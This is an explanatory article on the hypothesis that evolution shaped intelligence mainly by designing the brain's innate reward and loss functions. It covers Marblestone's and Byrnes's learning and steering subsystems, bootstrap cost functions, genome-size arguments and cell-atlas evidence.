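# Evolution as a designer of loss functions: the brain's steering subsystem

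## What the thesis claims and where it came from

Evolution as a designer of loss functions is a hypothesis about where animal intelligence comes from. It holds that natural selection produced a general-purpose learner and a large set of innate signals that train it, such as pain, sweetness, attraction to faces, and the satisfaction of finding something new. On this view, most of what an adult animal knows comes from learning within its lifetime, guided by these signals.

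The best-known advocate of the thesis is Adam Marblestone, who once worked on Google DeepMind's neuroscience team and now heads the research organization Convergent Research. *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* (Marblestone, Wayne and Kording, 2016) gave the first full statement of it. He returned to the idea in an essay for the magazine Asterisk and in *AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on 30 December 2025. By then he had combined it with the work of Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher. Byrnes divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem (the cortex and other regions that learn) and a Steering Subsystem (chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, which run reflexes and send teaching signals).

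A loss function, or cost function, measures the error that a learning system changes itself to reduce. A reward function scores what happens to an agent, and the agent learns to increase the score. "Teaching signal" covers both, along with anything else that guides how a learner changes, such as a target to predict. Evolution "writes" these functions only in the sense that animals whose genes built more useful ones left more offspring.

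### The parts of a learning system

Any learning system, artificial or biological, has parts that can vary independently. The architecture is the number of units, their arrangement in layers, and the connections between them. The learning rule determines how those connections change with experience. Most artificial networks use gradient descent, which adjusts every connection in the direction that lowers the error, and backpropagation computes that direction. The other parts are the starting weights, which are the strengths of the connections before any learning, and the teaching signals. Marblestone gave Patel roughly this list. Data also belongs on it, because two identical learners with identical losses will still diverge if one grows up hearing Finnish and the other Korean.

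In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes uses a board game to show how much the teaching signal matters. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. If a program of that type gets a reward of +1 for winning at Reversi and –1 for losing, it gets better at Reversi with training. Swapping the two signs changes only a tiny part of the code and leaves the architecture, the learning rule and the rules of the game as they were, but the program now learns to lose, and becomes superhuman at what Byrnes calls "Anti-Reversi". Byrnes complains that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) will typically spend a few paragraphs on what the reward should be, and the rest on how to maximize it.

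Swapping the signs changes what the program becomes good at, but gives no reason to expect it to learn faster. This distinction matters a good deal for how much one can conclude from the thesis.

### The three hypotheses of 2016

Marblestone, Greg Wayne and Konrad Kording proposed describing the brain in the terms of machine learning, with some changes. When they wrote their paper, neuroscientists mostly studied the details of neural codes and circuits, while machine learning researchers mostly optimized one function with a fairly uniform network.

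Their first hypothesis is that the brain optimizes cost functions. Neurons in an area can change their properties, such as the strength of their synapses, to get better at whatever the cost function defines as the area's job. Stated this loosely, the hypothesis has almost no content, because almost any process can be described as minimizing something. Physicists describe the path of a thrown ball that way. Marblestone and colleagues therefore made two more specific claims. The first is that the brain has efficient machinery for credit assignment, which means working out how much each of many connections, several layers deep, contributed to an error. Changing one connection at a time and keeping the changes that help would be far too slow for a large network. The second is that the brain has physical machinery for generating particular cost functions and delivering them to particular networks.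 Without that machinery, "this area minimizes prediction error" would only be a description that an observer had fitted to the area's behavior.

The second hypothesis is that cost functions differ between brain areas and change over development. One area might reduce errors of movement while another reduces surprise at visual input. An infant's visual system might learn first from a signal that favors simple contrasts, and later from one that favors faces. Unsupervised learning, which is learning from raw data without labels or rewards, has plenty of data to draw on, but Marblestone and colleagues saw no reason why a generic algorithm, however powerful, should extract just what a human needs to know, in the right order. Evolution would have to find a sequence of cost functions in which each stage prepares the next. Their example is the duckling, which first memorizes a template of its parent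 and then uses the template to set goals that help it learn other skills, such as foraging. They call a crude signal that starts such a sequence a bootstrap cost function. They also suggest that it may take far fewer biological resources to specify a cost function from which an animal can quickly learn a solution than to specify the solution itself.

According to the third hypothesis, all this optimization happens inside an architecture that is specialized from the start. The basal ganglia have a structure suited to learning from reward and choosing between discrete actions. Areas with many looping connections look suited to holding short-term memories, and the thalamus may route information between other regions. Programmers use different algorithms for different problems, and the paper suggests that the brain does too. It describes the brain as a kind of "society" of cost functions and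 trainable networks, a reference to Marvin Minsky's *Society of Mind*, and contrasts this view with theories in which the brain optimizes one given function with one kind of circuit.

### Why evolution might separate the optimizer from the cost functions

The paper's most distinctive argument comes near the end. The paper attributes deep learning's success to splitting the problem of learning into a general optimizer (backpropagation) and the craft of turning a task into a cost function to optimize. An engineer who wants a network to play the quiz game *Jeopardy!* keeps the same optimizer and designs a new cost function.

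Marblestone and colleagues conjecture that brains evolved the same split between optimizer and cost functions, and that it made evolution faster. If the whole cortex runs one general-purpose optimizer, a mutation that improves it helps vision, hearing and movement at once. A mutation that strengthens the signal drawing an infant toward faces changes what one area learns without affecting control of the limbs. If each area had instead evolved its own learning procedure with its goal built in, the first mutation would have helped only one area, and changing any goal would have risked breaking the learning procedure. The conjecture can be tested, because if selection tuned the cost functions one by one, each should have its own molecularly recognizable cells or synapses, so that a genetic change could affect one without affecting the rest.

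An older, similar-sounding view holds that every area of cortex runs the same unsupervised algorithm, such as one that minimizes prediction error, and that areas come to do different jobs only because they receive different inputs. Visual cortex, for example, is visual because it receives input from the optic nerve. In the 2016 proposal the optimizer is also the same everywhere, but the cost function varies from area to area along with the data. Each patch of cortex receives a specification of what counts as doing well, in addition to the signals it processes. Two patches that receive identical data could therefore learn different things, whereas on the older view they should learn the same thing.

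The authors left open where in the brain the split would be. Some cortical circuits might compute cost functions and send them to others. Or a single circuit might contain both the cost function and the optimizer, with wiring features that are the same across the cortex doing the optimizing and features that vary setting the goal. They added that the separation might not exist.

### Choosing a reward to maximize fitness

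Marblestone and colleagues called their account a framework, short of a formal specification. A formal version of one part of it, the choice of a reward function by evolution, already existed. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to explain why animals do things that bring no obvious benefit, such as the monkeys that will work for hours at a mechanical puzzle for no food. They wrote the evolutionary problem as an optimization, which in slightly simplified notation is:

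r⋆ = arg max over r ∈ R of 𝔼[ F(h) ], where E ∼ P and h ∼ ⟨A(r), E⟩

Here *A* is the learner, with its architecture, learning rule and settings all held fixed. *R* is the set of reward functions that *A* can use, and *r* is one of them. *E* is an environment drawn at random from *P*, a distribution over the environments such a creature might face. The history *h* is the full record of what *A* observes and does in *E* while learning from *r* for its whole life. *F* is fitness, a score for the whole life that stands in for reproductive success. 𝔼 is the average over environments and over chance events within a life. The best reward function, *r*⋆, is the one whose learners have the highest average fitness.

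The thesis describes two nested searches. An animal searches during its life for behavior that earns reward, and evolution searches across generations for the reward whose pursuit happens to increase reproductive fitness.

The obvious candidate for *r*⋆ is a reward equal to fitness, with one point per offspring and nothing for anything else. Since *R* includes this reward, *r*⋆ can never do worse than it. Singh and colleagues ran simulations to find out whether *r*⋆ can do better. In one, an agent lives on a grid of three dead-end corridors, each three squares long. A worm sits at the far end of one corridor. When the agent eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The agent can see a worm only when standing on the same square. Fitness is the number of worms eaten in 10,000 time steps. The agent builds a statistical model of its world as it goes and uses that model to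 plan at every step.

The reward was a weighted sum of two terms. The first rewards the agent for having just eaten. The second is 1 – 1/*c*, where *c* is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same situation, so it rewards the agent for doing something it has not done lately. The experimenters searched over the two weights and averaged the results over 200 sampled environments.

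| Reward function | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms eaten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fitness only | 1 | 0 | 1.086 |
| None (random behavior) | 0 | 0 | 60.51 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.70 |

An agent driven only to eat gets about one worm in its lifetime, far fewer than an agent that moves at random. It gets stuck because its model treats the current observation as a complete description of the world, and so keeps predicting food where the agent found it before. A strong preference for novelty keeps the agent moving through the corridors despite the flawed model.

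A second simulation gave a similar result for play. Food comes in closed boxes, which stay empty for the first half of the agent's life, so nothing the agent does can raise its fitness during that time. The best of some 54,000 reward functions still made opening a box less unpleasant than the agent's usual hunger. Agents with that reward function learned to reach and open boxes before there was any food, so they were ready when it arrived. In the Asterisk essay, Marblestone explains more generally that a reward for survival or reproduction would come far too late to teach a young animal anything.

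These are toy worlds, and the experimenters chose the novelty term because they expected it to help. The result can also count against the thesis. Singh and colleagues stress that such rewards compensate for the learner's limits, such as a short life or, in the corridors, a model with no memory of where the agent has just been. An agent with that memory should gain less from the novelty reward, so evolution could have improved the learner instead. The formula can't be used to tell which it did more, because it holds *A* fixed and varies only *r*. It follows easily enough from the mathematics that evolution works on rewards, but the claim that it worked *mainly* on rewards is an empirical one about history.

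### What changed by 2025

In the Asterisk essay, Marblestone sorts modern AI research into architectures, learning rules and training signals. He thinks researchers have largely mastered the first two but left training signals "deeply underexplored". He made the same point to Patel, saying that machine learning researchers like mathematically simple losses, such as the error in predicting the next word, whereas evolution may have built many complicated ones for different brain areas, switched on at different ages. He compared these losses to a lot of Python code that generates a curriculum.

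This matches the second hypothesis of the 2016 paper, but the emphasis has changed. The 2016 paper made specialized architecture a separate hypothesis and allowed patches of cortex to compute cost functions locally or for one another. It also warned that error signals for training a circuit are not the same as rewards, and that the brain is not simply one big system trained on reward. In the interview, the important signals mostly come from below the cortex, from Byrnes's Steering Subsystem. Marblestone suggests that the cortex itself might be a very general prediction engine, with each area learning to predict any part of its input from any other part, but he says no one knows. If this is right, the cortex looks more like the uniform learner of the older view than it did in 2016, and much of the variety is instead in what the areas have to predict, which includes the animal's own innate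 reactions.

Marblestone is also more tentative than the episode's publicity. According to the tagline, the brain's secret sauce is "its reward functions, not its architecture". He called the neglect of loss functions "my personal hunch", and when Patel asked about representations, he allowed that evolution may have changed the architecture too. His suggestion about where evolved knowledge is stored is more definite. If the Learning Subsystem starts life with little built-in knowledge, then evolved knowledge must lie mostly in innate behaviors and bootstrapping cost functions, and hardly at all in pre-trained connections.

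Others have since adopted the stronger version. In *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, Chen and Macosko (2026) adopt the division into learning and steering and call the steering side the organism's reward function. They attribute what each cortical area does mostly to its inputs and training data, and the modest differences between areas to adjustments in architecture and settings. Their account leaves little room for the 2016 idea that each area has its own cost function. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel writes that evolution probably found good settings and good loss functions, and he credits Marblestone with arguing that the loss functions were "the more significant find".

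### Speed, species and values

People who discuss the thesis tend to conflate three claims that need different evidence. Innate teaching signals might explain (a) how fast brains learn, (b) what each species learns, or (c) what people value.

Claim (a) is the one that interests AI companies. Patel estimates that a person takes in about 200 million words by adulthood, while developers train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), which is fifty thousand to a million or more times as much. The corridor experiment shows that a better reward can greatly help a limited learner, and the 2016 paper proposed bootstrap cost functions to save data. But the human advantage could equally come from a better learning rule or from earlier experience. A commenter on *We need a field of Reward Function Design* argues that the reward function is probably not the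 main reason teenagers need only a short driving course, since they bring years of life in the world to roads that people designed for people. Byrnes, the theorist Marblestone relies on most, does think brains learn from less data than current networks do, but he does not base this claim on rewards. In the comments on *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, where he rejects the idea that brains are just enormous language models, the differences he lists are mostly features of the learner. He says that brains never stop learning, that they plan with a model of the world, and that the circuits of the cortex look nothing like the layers of a language model.

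Claim (b) applies the Reversi example to biology, and it is better supported. The Asterisk essay suggests that young squirrels have signals that draw them to acorns, that beavers may find it rewarding to pick up sticks, and that human infants attend to faces and voices. On this account, squirrels learn to bury nuts and humans learn to deceive one another because their signals differ, even though the learning parts of their brains have much the same structure. None of this requires fast learning. Bodies and surroundings must also explain some of the difference, since squirrels have paws and grow up among trees.

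Claim (c) concerns what people want, not what they are good at. Chen and Macosko count loneliness and embarrassment among the innate aversions, alongside thirst and itch, and they treat compassion and curiosity as innate drives. Even if (b) is true, (c) needs a further step. A signal that makes a baby look at faces can explain why the adult is an expert on faces, but it doesn't by itself explain why the adult lies awake worrying about a distant colleague's opinion. Marblestone fills this gap with what Byrnes calls Thought Assessors, learned circuits that predict the Steering Subsystem's reactions.

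Marblestone himself gives a reason to keep (a) and (c) apart. He told Patel that, in Byrnes's view, a system needs far fewer innate signals to become intelligent than to acquire human-like social instincts and ethics. He noted that language models already learn language without the eye contact that a human infant seems to need. If so, innate rewards could explain much of what people care about but rather little of how quickly they learn, even though the interview began with the question of how brains do so much with so little data.

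## How fixed innate signals can teach concepts evolution never met

A genome can easily make sugar rewarding, because the tongue has receptors for it and the genes that build them can also build a nerve from them to a reward circuit. No sense organ detects debt, yet people lose sleep over it, and they feel ashamed when a scientist they admire catches them in a mistake. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, raised this problem in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (Patel, 2025), an episode of the same podcast from a month before Marblestone's interview. As Marblestone recalled it to Patel, Sutskever knew of no good theory of how evolution encodes high-level desires.

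Genes can guide a nerve fiber from one type of cell to another, but they can't specify in advance a connection to the neurons that represent "scientist". The cortex learns its concepts from experience, so those neurons differ from person to person, and for most of human history nobody had any. The Asterisk essay treats this wiring problem as a version of the symbol grounding problem, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's name for the question of how symbols get connected to the things they refer to.

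### Two subsystems, each with its own senses

Byrnes's answer starts from his division of the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a much smaller Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90% of the human brain by volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Genes fix its learning algorithms and general layout, but its billions or trillions of adjustable connections start out random, so its outputs are useless at first. Byrnes compares the contents of the Steering Subsystem to "business logic", a programmer's term for code that directly implements particular rules, such as the tax rules in tax software. Marblestone adds that the hypothalamus and brainstem change somewhat over a lifetime, though far less than the cortex.

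The Steering Subsystem sends the Learning Subsystem rewards, corrections for particular circuits, and settings that turn learning up or down in particular places. The Learning Subsystem sends back commands and predictions of what the Steering Subsystem is about to do. The Steering Subsystem can also act alone, which makes sense for anything that has to work at birth or that an animal must never get wrong. Mice, for example, have a brainstem circuit that responds to an expanding dark blob in the upper visual field, which is often a diving bird. This circuit connects directly to another that makes the mouse run.

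The visual cortex may also learn to recognize expanding dark blobs, but which neurons will do so, and whether any will, depends on learning, so the genome can't connect them to the running circuit in advance. The blob detector has to be in tissue whose wiring is innate. On Byrnes's account, the Steering Subsystem therefore needs its own sensory processing. For vision it has the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that responds to motion, faces and threats, often before the cortex has finished processing the scene. Taste also has two processing areas, one in the brainstem and one in the cortex. Byrnes thinks an engineer who wanted both a flexible learner and dependable reflexes would have to build both sensory systems, whereas the neuroscientist David Linden has cited such duplication as a sign of evolution's clumsy design.

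A commenter on Byrnes's *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 4: the short-term predictor* suggested, as a compromise, that genes preset a few connections inside circuits that otherwise learn. The commenter doubted that a brainstem alone could get a newborn opossum, after a pregnancy of under two weeks, into its mother's pouch and onto a teat. Byrnes cited a 1982 experiment in which infant rats still suckled normally after their cortex was removed. The result is suggestive at most, since the cortex is only one part of the Learning Subsystem. He also said he could accept a few preset connections, because the circuits would still need teaching signals and the genome still couldn't predict what most of their neurons would come to represent.

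The earliest vertebrates already had simple versions of both the learning and steering subsystems, and both have since become more elaborate. Byrnes therefore rejects the discredited "triune brain" theory, in which evolution added a mammalian cortex on top of a reptilian core, though his division of the brain looks a lot like it. The two subsystems have not grown equally. The telencephalon, which consists mostly of learning regions, takes up 22% of a frog's brain, 45% of a crocodile's and 87% of a human's. Byrnes infers that flexible intelligence needs a very large learner, which somewhat weakens the case for crediting human ability mainly to better teaching signals.

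### Training a hand detector without labels

Innate detectors work only for things that look much the same in every generation. One way to go further is to use a crude innate detector to train a better one. Marblestone and colleagues took their main example of such a bootstrap cost function from a computer model of infant vision. In *From simple innate biases to complex visual concepts*, Ullman, Harari and Dorfman (2012) set out to explain how babies learn, within months, to recognize hands and follow another person's gaze. Hands are hard to learn from raw video because they change shape constantly and rarely stand out from the scene, so a system that only looks for statistical regularities is unlikely to single them out.

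The model begins with a detector for "mover" events, in which a moving patch of the image touches a stationary patch and leaves it changed. The program divides each frame into cells of 30 by 30 pixels. It registers an event when a cell stays still for at least two seconds, motion enters and leaves it within a second, and the cell then stays still for two more seconds but looks different. A hand picking up a cup or putting one down produces this sequence, which the program can detect without recognizing any objects. A person walking past doesn't produce it, because the background looks the same afterwards.

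The researchers used 30 black-and-white videos, about 65 minutes long in total, of people walking, gesturing and handling things, and scaled them to match the eyesight of an infant three to six months old. The program cut out a small image around each mover event, and 2,500 of these images served as examples of hands, though only about 65% of them contained one. An ordinary image classifier trained on them still reached 97% precision, meaning that 97% of what it marked as hands were hands. But it found only 2% of the hands in the test videos (its recall), because it had learned only the few shapes that hands take when they grasp things.

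To find the rest, the program added a second classifier that locates a hand from the rest of the body, working outward from the face. The two classifiers then trained each other. A hand of unfamiliar shape on an arm in a familiar pose gave the appearance classifier a new example, and a familiar hand on an arm in an unfamiliar pose gave the body classifier a new pose. After three passes through the videos, the combined detector performed almost as well as one trained on hands that people had labeled.

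The program learned to detect gaze direction from the same mover events. People tend to look at an object as they reach for it, so the program stored the face present at the start of each event, together with the direction from the face to the event. To estimate gaze for a new face, it averaged the directions stored with the ten most similar faces. On people not in its training data, it was nearly as accurate as two human observers. The test was fairly easy because it covered only directions within the flat image, relied on a ready-made face detector, and left out 80 of 887 images, in which either that detector had failed or both observers were wrong by more than 30 degrees. In the experiment, mover events trained both the hand and gaze detectors, whereas the Asterisk essay says the hand detector trains the gaze detector.

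Ullman and colleagues also tested whether a less specific cue would work as well. They counted how many of the 2,500 best candidate images from each cue contained a hand.

| Cue for picking out candidate images | Share containing a hand |
| --- | --- |
| Regions likely to contain some object | 0.2% |
| Visually striking regions | 0.5% |
| Features typical of images of people | 1.8% |
| Any motion | 16.8% |
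| Mover events | 64.7% |

A detector trained by watching one's own hands also did poorly, with about 15% precision at the same 2% recall on freely moving hands. These comparisons used methods from 2012, and unsupervised learning has improved greatly since then. They show that the mover cue makes the problem easy for a weak learner, but not that a strong learner would need it.

A detector can become better than the one that trained it because the two use different information. This is Marblestone and colleagues' answer to what they call a "chicken and egg" problem. The mover detector responds only to motion, so it can't find a hand resting on a table. The classifier learns what the hands in its examples look like, and can then find them in a still image. About a third of its examples are mistakes, but it can still learn what hands look like because hands resemble one another, while the mistakes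 presumably have little in common.

Nobody has shown that infants learn this way. Ullman and colleagues suggest testing whether brain regions specialized for hands start to respond to a mechanical device when young monkeys regularly see it moving objects, as they predict. They leave open whether the mover detector is innate or infants learn it very early from a simpler cue.

### From a flinch to the word "spider"

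Recognizing hands doesn't make a baby care about them. Byrnes uses Thought Assessors to explain how perception leads to motivation. They learn in a similar way, but they predict the animal's own innate reactions instead of labeling objects.

Marblestone explained this to Patel using the example of a spider. Something small and dark darts toward a person. The superior colliculus detects it, a group of neurons in the hypothalamus fires, and the person flinches. The flinch produces a negative reward, so the person learns to avoid whatever led to it. The flinch also trains a second circuit, perhaps in the amygdala, to predict a flinch a moment in advance.

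The core of this second circuit is what Byrnes calls a short-term predictor. It has an output, a supervisor signal that provides the correct output shortly afterwards, and many context signals, which can be almost anything going on in the Learning Subsystem and are mostly irrelevant. In the simplest version, the circuit strengthens its connections from the context signals that tend to be active about 0.3 seconds before the supervisor signal. A golfer who gets hit in the face half a second after someone yells "Fore!" will soon flinch at the yell. Learning this way can be faster than learning from reward, because the supervisor signal specifies the correct output, whereas a bad reward indicates only that something went wrong.

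This avoids the wiring problem. The flinch neurons are innate, so genes can connect a predictor to them. The genes don't have to specify the predictor's inputs precisely, because learning will find the useful neurons wherever they turn out to be. Byrnes says that everyone therefore has a predictor for goosebumps, but nobody has one for debt. If debt gives someone goosebumps, the goosebumps predictor has learned to respond to the idea of debt.

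A small made-up example shows how this works. (The numbers are an illustration and don't come from any experiment.) Suppose a flinch predictor has three inputs, each either on (1) or off (0):

- the concept "spider", which is on whether the person sees a spider or hears the word
- small movement nearby
- being in the kitchen

Each input has a weight that starts at zero, and the output is the sum of the active inputs' weights. After each event, the weight of every active input changes by half the error, which is the right answer (1 for a flinch, 0 for none) minus the output.

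The person's life consists of three events, repeated in rounds. In the kitchen, a spider they have already noticed darts at them and they flinch. All three inputs are on. Outdoors, a leaf blows past and they don't flinch. Only "small movement" is on. Later they cook dinner and nothing happens. Only "kitchen" is on.

The first spider finds the output at 0 when it should be 1, so all three weights rise to 0.5. The leaf then produces an output of 0.5 when it should produce 0, which cuts the movement weight to 0.25, and dinner does the same to the kitchen weight. Further rounds give these weights:

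| Rounds completed | "Spider" | Small movement | Kitchen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Now someone in the garden says "spider". Only the first input is on, so the output equals its weight. If a flinch requires an output of 0.7, the word has no effect after one round, but after five it makes the person flinch. The predictor has never received a correction for the word itself. All the generalization in this example comes from the cortex, which had already learned to use the same neurons for the animal and its name.

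### Why the response doesn't fade

One problem with this example is that people usually mention spiders when no spider is present. If each such mention counted as an event whose right answer is 0, the "spider" weight would fall from 0.91 to 0.46 after the first and to 0.23 after the second, and people would soon stop reacting to the word.

Byrnes deals with this in a toy model where an innate switch changes what the supervisor signal contains. When the Steering Subsystem has its own evidence, such as when the colliculus detects a threat, the switch is in "override mode" and the supervisor signal carries the innate circuit's output. Otherwise, the switch is in "defer-to-predictor mode". The Steering Subsystem then produces whatever reaction corresponds to the predictor's output, and the supervisor signal is a copy of that output. If the word "spider" produces an output of 0.91 in this mode,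 the supervisor signal is also 0.91, so the error is zero and the weight doesn't change.

Any output counts as correct in this mode, so only the overrides keep the predictor accurate. Overrides can also erase a reaction. Byrnes cites a story from the psychiatrist David Burns, who was afraid of heights as a teenager. His drama teacher had him stand at the top of a 12-foot ladder until the fear went away. The fear stayed at full strength for more than ten minutes, then suddenly vanished and did not return. Byrnes guesses that an innate circuit eventually forced the body's alarm off, which gave the fear predictor an error to learn from. If so, someone who always climbs down early could stay afraid for life.

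The model gets more complicated when the person's thoughts move on. As the context changes, each new output serves as the right answer for the one before it. This lets a chain of short predictions reach minutes ahead, so the thought of lunch can start the digestive juices flowing on the way to the restaurant. But if someone hears "spider" and a moment later is thinking about lunch, the flinch predictor's output drops to zero, and the same rule would make the "spider" weight fall after all. For the predictor of overall value, Byrnes suggests that the brain briefly switches learning off when attention jumps to something unrelated. The flinch predictor would presumably need something similar. Byrnes has worked through the model only in his head, without simulating it, so it is unclear whether the response would last.

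In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes argues that the brain needs these predictors in addition to its value function, a learned estimate of future reward. The genome can build a reward function that penalizes a big spider in view, but not one that directly detects a spider the person merely has reason to believe is nearby. At first the value function would treat the two situations alike, because they share so many associations. But the hidden spider never produces a negative reward, so with experience the value function would learn the difference. A person could then see a spider, close their eyes and feel fine.

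Byrnes calls this generalization downstream of the reward, and in his view further learning tends to undo it. A Thought Assessor generalizes upstream of the reward, because the Steering Subsystem uses its output as one input when calculating reward. Believing that a spider is nearby produces a real negative reward, so further learning doesn't undo the value function's response. This also explains how people can get a reward just by thinking, as when someone realizes an hour later that a confusing remark was a compliment.

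Some dispute that downstream generalization has to fade. Byrnes's *Against empathy-by-default* quotes an argument that a learned model of reward will naturally generalize from an agent's own experiences to those of others, as long as the agent represents the two in similar ways. Even a purely selfish reward function would then produce a basic kind of empathy. The disagreement is over how finely the learner comes to distinguish the two cases. A learner that kept lumping them together would not need Thought Assessors to keep reacting to both. Byrnes expects that a capable learner with a lifetime of corrections will tell them apart, and it's hard to see why people would learn the difference between a spider and a picture of one but not between their own toothache and somebody else's.

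### Shame in front of a scientist

Marblestone answers Sutskever's question with an example. He had just described the ideas of Yann LeCun, a well-known AI researcher, on the podcast. He imagines LeCun listening and objecting that he got them wrong, and he feels ashamed. Neither LeCun nor podcasts existed when the brain's innate signals evolved. If shame works roughly as the flinch does, the Steering Subsystem has some crude innate cues for friendliness and social status, and an innate reaction when someone important is displeased. A Thought Assessor would learn to predict that reaction, first from a parent's angry face and later from increasingly abstract ideas about other people's opinions. Eventually, the thought "LeCun is annoyed with me" would be enough to trigger the reaction. The resulting negative reward would lead Marblestone to describe LeCun's work more carefully next time.

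The early steps are much less certain than they are for the spider. A simple visual circuit can plausibly detect a small dark thing moving fast, but nobody has identified a comparable pattern for "someone important thinks less of me". Laughter falls in between. Byrnes proposes that its innate trigger is a mild sign of danger in an otherwise safe situation, which would fit both tickling and peekaboo, and researchers have found laughter circuits in the brains of tickled rats. His proposal for the social emotions, *Neuroscience of human social instincts: a sketch*, relies on innate circuits that register when a person is thinking about someone else and whether that someone is a friend or an enemy. Most of these circuits are hypothetical. Byrnes also doesn't expect innate circuits to neatly match English emotion words, so there may be no single "shame" reaction for a Thought Assessor to predict.

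Even with the right circuits in place, the reaction to an angry parent would carry over to a disappointed stranger only if the cortex represented the two similarly enough, and no one has shown that it does. The Asterisk essay describes Byrnes's theory as "far from validated in its details". Marblestone told Patel that it is "very speculative" and that he finds it hard to say exactly what the next experiment should be.

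## Evidence and objections from brains, genomes and machines

Thought Assessors are hard to test directly, but researchers can check the broader thesis's claims about genomes, cells and teaching signals. Most of the evidence concerns claim (b), that innate signals explain what each species learns, and much less concerns claim (a), that they explain how fast brains learn.

### What fits in a genome

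People sometimes compare evolution to the pretraining of a language model, which sets billions of connection strengths before anyone uses the model. Patel suggested to Marblestone that the genome is too small for this comparison to hold. He said reward functions would fit easily, because each takes about a line of Python and a thousand lines take up little space.

Patel gave the size of the human genome as 3 gigabytes, but it is about 750 megabytes. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs, and each is one of four letters, which takes two bits to record, for a total of 6 billion bits. (A file that uses a whole byte for each letter would take 3 gigabytes.) The smaller figure strengthens his argument because it leaves even less room for stored connections.

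Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, estimated how much room those connections would need. The human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 synapses each, so it has at least 10¹⁴ connections. Picking out one target neuron among 10¹¹ takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits. The full list would therefore need:

10¹⁴ connections × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

This is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, even if every base pair were devoted to the brain and the list left out how strong each connection is. In reality, much of the genome goes to keeping cells alive, which is why humans share so many genes with yeast. The roundworm *C. elegans*, with 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, has plenty of room in its genome for a complete wiring list. A mammal could evolve a bigger genome, but even one the size of the marbled lungfish's, which is more than 40 times the size of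 the human genome, would be about 15,000 times too small.

The genome is too small to list the brain's connections one by one, but it has room for a compact reward function. A thousand lines of code with 80 characters each would take 80 kilobytes, or about 0.01% of the genome. But this figure understates the genetic information needed, because a rule such as "flinch if something small skitters toward you" works only if genes also build a visual system that can detect skittering. When Patel raised this problem, Marblestone answered that it was all the more reason to expect a lot of the genome to go into wiring the Steering Subsystem.

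Zador draws a different conclusion from the same numbers. Genes can store rules for wiring neurons, and a short rule can specify a very large network. For example, "connect to your four nearest neighbors" produces a grid of any size. He calls the limit on what genes can transmit the "genomic bottleneck" and argues that evolution has still encoded enough useful wiring in the genome to make most animal behavior innate.

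He and his colleagues later tested whether compact rules can encode real skills. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi et al., 2024), they used a small "genomic" network to wire a large one. In the simplest version, each neuron in the large network has a ten-digit binary label, which stands for the molecules on its surface. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them, so running it on every pair builds the whole large network. They trained the large network briefly on a task, adjusted the small network to reproduce the resulting connections, and rebuilt the large network from the small one. They repeated this cycle hundreds of times.

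| Task | Compression | Accuracy before any training | Accuracy of a fully trained network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Small color photographs | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

A randomly wired network gets about 10% on either task. The method still worked on a video game at about 3,500-fold compression. This is far below the 600,000-fold gap in humans, and the method feeds what each network learns back into its "genome", which biological evolution can't do. Still, a real brain also seems to allow a compact description. According to *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila*, the fruit fly's 131,811 classified neurons fall into 8,453 types, and a successful model of much of the fly's visual system needed only 734 adjustable numbers because it set them by cell type.

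We can't tell from genome size whether evolution specified mostly rewards or mostly wiring. The two overlap, because genes have to wire up a reward circuit like any other circuit. Zador and Marblestone disagree about whether useful innate wiring extends to the parts of the brain that learn.

One of Shuvaev and colleagues' results also bears on claim (a). On the photographs, the compressed network started far ahead but improved no faster than a randomly wired network that had reached the same score, although the researchers had expected it to learn faster. An animal that does well soon after birth may therefore have a good starting point and an ordinary learning rate. The researchers had also hoped that the network's skills would carry over to new tasks. Wiring evolved for digits slightly slowed the learning of clothing categories, but wiring evolved for photographs helped with house numbers.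 Transferring all nine layers cut training from about 20 passes through the data to one, though copying the original connections worked just as well. Compression beat copying when the researchers transferred only the lowest layers. With the first layer alone, the network reached 50% accuracy after about 3.2 passes instead of 4.8.

### What the cell atlases show

The 2016 paper predicted that separately evolved cost functions would have their own molecularly recognizable cells or synapses. Marblestone explained to Patel that a learning region can repeat the same few cell types many times and leave the details to experience, but an innate circuit needs particular neurons to connect without any learning. They most likely do this by carrying surface molecules that recognize each other. If so, the Steering Subsystem should have many more cell types than the Learning Subsystem.

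Two teams published atlases of the whole mouse brain in December 2023. Both measured which genes were active in millions of individual cells and grouped cells with similar activity into clusters, which serve as candidate cell types. Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues (2023), in *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain*, found 4,998 clusters. This is the atlas Marblestone cites. Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023), in *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, found 5,322, of which 5,205 were neurons, and sorted the neurons into broad groups:

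| Group of neurons | Clusters |
| --- | --- |
| Excitatory neurons of the cortex, hippocampus and olfactory areas | 517 |
| Inhibitory neurons of the cortex, striatum and nearby regions | 1,051 |
| Hypothalamus and extended amygdala | 1,404 |
| Excitatory neurons of the thalamus and habenula | 148 |
| Excitatory, serotonin and dopamine neurons of the midbrain and hindbrain | 1,431 |
| Inhibitory neurons of the midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum | 1,040 |

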